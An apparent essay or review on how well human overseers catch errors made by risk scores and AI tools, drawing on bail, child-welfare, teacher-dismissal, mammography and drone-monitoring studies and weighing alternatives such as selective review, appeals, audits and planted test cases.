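In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 Americans estimated the chance that defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants. Courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew the outcomes. Some participants also saw a risk score from a statistical model.

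Participants without the score wrongly rated 17.7% of the harmless defendants as likely to break the rules. The score reduced this to 14.8%, but the model alone would have made this mistake only 10.1% of the time. The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to do. Their opinions of the model's accuracy had no detectable relationship to its accuracy on the cases they saw, although 25 cases give little basis for judging it.

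Participants used the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it moved estimates 68% of the way towards the score for Black defendants and 54% for white ones. Participants also gave estimates above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. The second difference seems to come from details such as previous convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The model had already taken these into account, so participants in effect counted them twice.

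In another paper that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting risk scores for bail and for loans. Most of the presentations made people's predictions more accurate, but none led people to rely more on the scores when the scores were more accurate.

The figures in Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, allow an estimate of r and q. In their first study, 103 Americans predicted whether each of 50 Florida defendants would reoffend within two years. They then saw the prediction of a program that was right 68% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, and 1,168 of their 5,150 final answers differed from the program's. These numbers imply that participants rejected about 25% of its wrong predictions (r) and 21% of its right ones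 (q). The ratio r ÷ q was therefore about 1.2, but it had to exceed 2.1 for participants to be more accurate than the program.

People did not follow the program more when they learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, or when they were offered a bonus for accuracy. Each of these groups had only 20 people, though, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. A bonus for following the program did make people follow it more, but an official who is paid more for agreeing with the machine isn't much of a safeguard.

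### Officials who caught wrong scores

Research on oversight is mostly theoretical or based on artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. A technical fault in Pennsylvania provided some rare evidence from real decisions. Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the program flags a case as especially risky, they need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

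For a while, the program showed wrong scores because some of its data was wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The workers seem to have chosen well, since social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

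The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the program had wrongly flagged as especially risky, compared with 66% of all the cases it flagged. Some of the decisions not to investigate may have been sensible, because the recalculated score is only an estimate of risk and the workers had other things to consider.

The workers may have done better than the participants in the bail experiments because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, they had heard the call and could look up the county's records, which still contained the correct data. They had also learned the job before the program existed. New workers who have always had a score in front of them might notice less.

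### Overruling the machine selectively

Critics of oversight also worry that officials will follow a machine mainly when it confirms their prejudices. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested this in the Netherlands by asking people which of three teachers should lose their job. Either an algorithm or human experts gave one teacher the lowest score for predicted performance, but a human resources officer wrote the worst assessment of a different teacher.

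In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% followed the algorithm's score and 11.9% followed the experts', so people were no more likely to defer to the algorithm than to the experts. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment, even though they had read that the score was 95% accurate. If that figure was right, many of them probably overruled a good prediction.

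A second experiment varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Citizens followed the score 8.6% of the time when the name was Dutch and 12.3% when it was Moroccan. The evidence for this difference is weak because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores a possible effect in the other direction.

The third experiment did find an effect in the opposite direction. Its 1,345 civil servants followed the score 8.3% of the time for a Dutch name and 5.0% for a Moroccan one, and they followed the algorithm less than they followed the experts. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which tax officials using an algorithm wrongly accused families, many of them from ethnic minorities, of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains the result. The civil servants may really have become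 more careful, or they may only have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey linked to the government.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Hardly anyone in the teacher experiments deferred to the algorithm, but radiologists sometimes defer far too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct in order to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table shows the radiologists' estimated accuracy on those 40 mammograms, using the formula with a = 0.7.

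| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The simulated AI was right on 70% of these mammograms, so only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. A hospital would probably not buy a product that was wrong this often. A more accurate product would give doctors fewer wrong answers to follow, but they would also find it harder to improve on.

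A simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found a similar pattern. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement with the same model, which is now outdated. Language models often diagnose as well as doctors and sometimes better, according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, so a doctor who checks their work will find it hard to improve on.

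Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The doctors' notes were indistinguishable from those of doctors who worked without it, which the researchers take as strong evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. It could also mean that the chatbot had little influence on them. The notes don't show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

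### Can oversight make a bad system look good?

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Yiling Chen, later examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies fail to help. They also do harm, in Green's view, by making it easier to defend algorithms that governments should not use at all.

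Green gives the example of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a COMPAS risk score. Loomis objected that the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the scores, as long as they received warnings about the program's limits and did not treat a score as decisive. The ruling relies on judges being able to tell when to disregard a score. If they are no better at this than the participants in the bail experiments, the court's conditions protect defendants much less than they seem to.

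The Dutch benefits scandal also supports Green's argument. The algorithm used nationality to flag claims as risky, and tax officials then checked those claims by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. Despite the manual checks, families had to repay tens of thousands of euros they did not owe.

Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and would give the public a chance to review both. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argues instead for strengthening the oversight, with a law that requires genuine review rather than a token gesture. Green would presumably reply that careful people also miss a machine's errors, so demanding more effort from them may not be enough.

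A better objection is that average accuracy hides rare disasters. The fault at the Allegheny hotline is a good example, because the program could not detect that its data were wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as one layer of safety among several. On this view, an overseer can be worth having even if they add nothing on most days.

But this kind of insurance can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose a machine is normally right 95% of the time, but a fault reduces this to 50% for 1% of the time. The official from the earlier example would raise accuracy by 12.5 percentage points during the fault and lower it by 3.25 points the rest of the time. To make up for that, a mistake during the fault would have to do about 26 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is plausible if the fault makes a missile battery target airliners, but less so if the machine handles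 parking permits. The official would also add far fewer errors if they could only stop the whole system, not change individual decisions.

### Does the overseer feel responsible?

Another reply to Green is that oversight gives people someone who can answer for a decision, even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. But the overseer needs real control to do that, and without it they just take the blame. Taking away some of that control is also the simplest way to make a poor overseer more accurate, so the two aims can conflict.

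In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose between six actions. For some participants, an AI had blocked the actions it considered unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one.

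People with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had understood the situation less and contributed less to the crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so people seem able to feel responsible even when their options are somewhat restricted. But only the group with one option made significantly better decisions, so no arrangement in the study both improved decisions and left the overseer feeling fully responsible.

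People with one option were in much the same position as an official who can either sign a ruling or do nothing. They could refuse the option, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. The paper is inconsistent on whether they shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract says the groups did not differ in how responsible they thought the AI was, but its results section reports a difference between people with one option and people with six.

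People can feel responsible for a decision without being responsible for it. A company could give its overseers two options, one of them obviously useless, so that they would feel responsible for whatever the AI chose. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

### Alternatives to approving every case

An official can review only the doubtful cases if the machine's confidence scores help identify its errors. Suppose the machine with 90% accuracy passes on the 200 cases in 1,000 with the lowest scores, and that it is right in 130 of them. Review then improves accuracy if r ÷ q exceeds only 1.9, because the machine is wrong in the other 70. The same official would correct 21 errors and spoil between 6 and 7 right answers, which raises accuracy to about 91.5%. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would have lowered it to 88.5% and taken five times as long.

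Some evidence supports this approach. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a method of dividing medical diagnoses between a machine and doctors that was more accurate than either alone. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations also did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. The amount of work saved depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its cases and the other 39.2%. The most likely explanation is that one was better at identifying which of its answers were doubtful.

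The weakness of this design is that people don't review the mistakes a program makes with high confidence. The Allegheny program could have assigned very high confidence to a score that it had calculated from wrong data.

With appeals, the people affected choose which decisions an official reviews. They often have information that the machine lacked, for example that they were mistaken for someone else, so the official gets new information, and a higher share of the decisions reviewed are wrong. But people appeal only against decisions that hurt them. A prisoner can challenge a score that is too high, while nobody challenges one that is too low. Some people who are hurt can't appeal, such as a neglected child whose case the hotline decided not to investigate. An appeal can also come too late, for example after someone has lost their home. The permit experiment found that people value appeals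 highly, but this doesn't show how many mistakes appeals correct.

In an audit, someone examines a sample of past decisions to find out how often the machine is wrong, and about whom. A random sample of 1,000 decisions is enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Audits can reveal patterns that individual cases don't show. The Allegheny workers made up for many wrong scores but apparently didn't realise that the program had a fault. A routine comparison of the displayed scores with recalculated ones would have exposed it. But an audit doesn't help the people already wronged by the machine's decisions. It also needs some way to establish the right answer, which bail and parole decisions often lack.

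A court or hospital can also test its overseers by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows, including some where the machine's answer has been made wrong on purpose. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. Asking overseers how well they are doing can't replace these tests. In an experiment cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervising an AI that writes software were confident even as they missed its defects.

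Such tests could also show which working methods help. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards. But an official who judges first has to do the whole job without help, and may then ignore good advice, as most participants in the Florida study did.

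There is little direct evidence that testing overseers improves decisions about people's lives. Testing would also take many cases. An official who catches 30% of errors on average could easily catch anywhere from none to six of 10 planted ones. To learn whether an official overrules fewer than one in 330 of the machine's right answers, a court would need well over a thousand cases in which the machine was right. Officials who knew about the tests might also become suspicious of the machine and overrule more of its right answers, so a court should count these mistakes as carefully as the errors officials catch.
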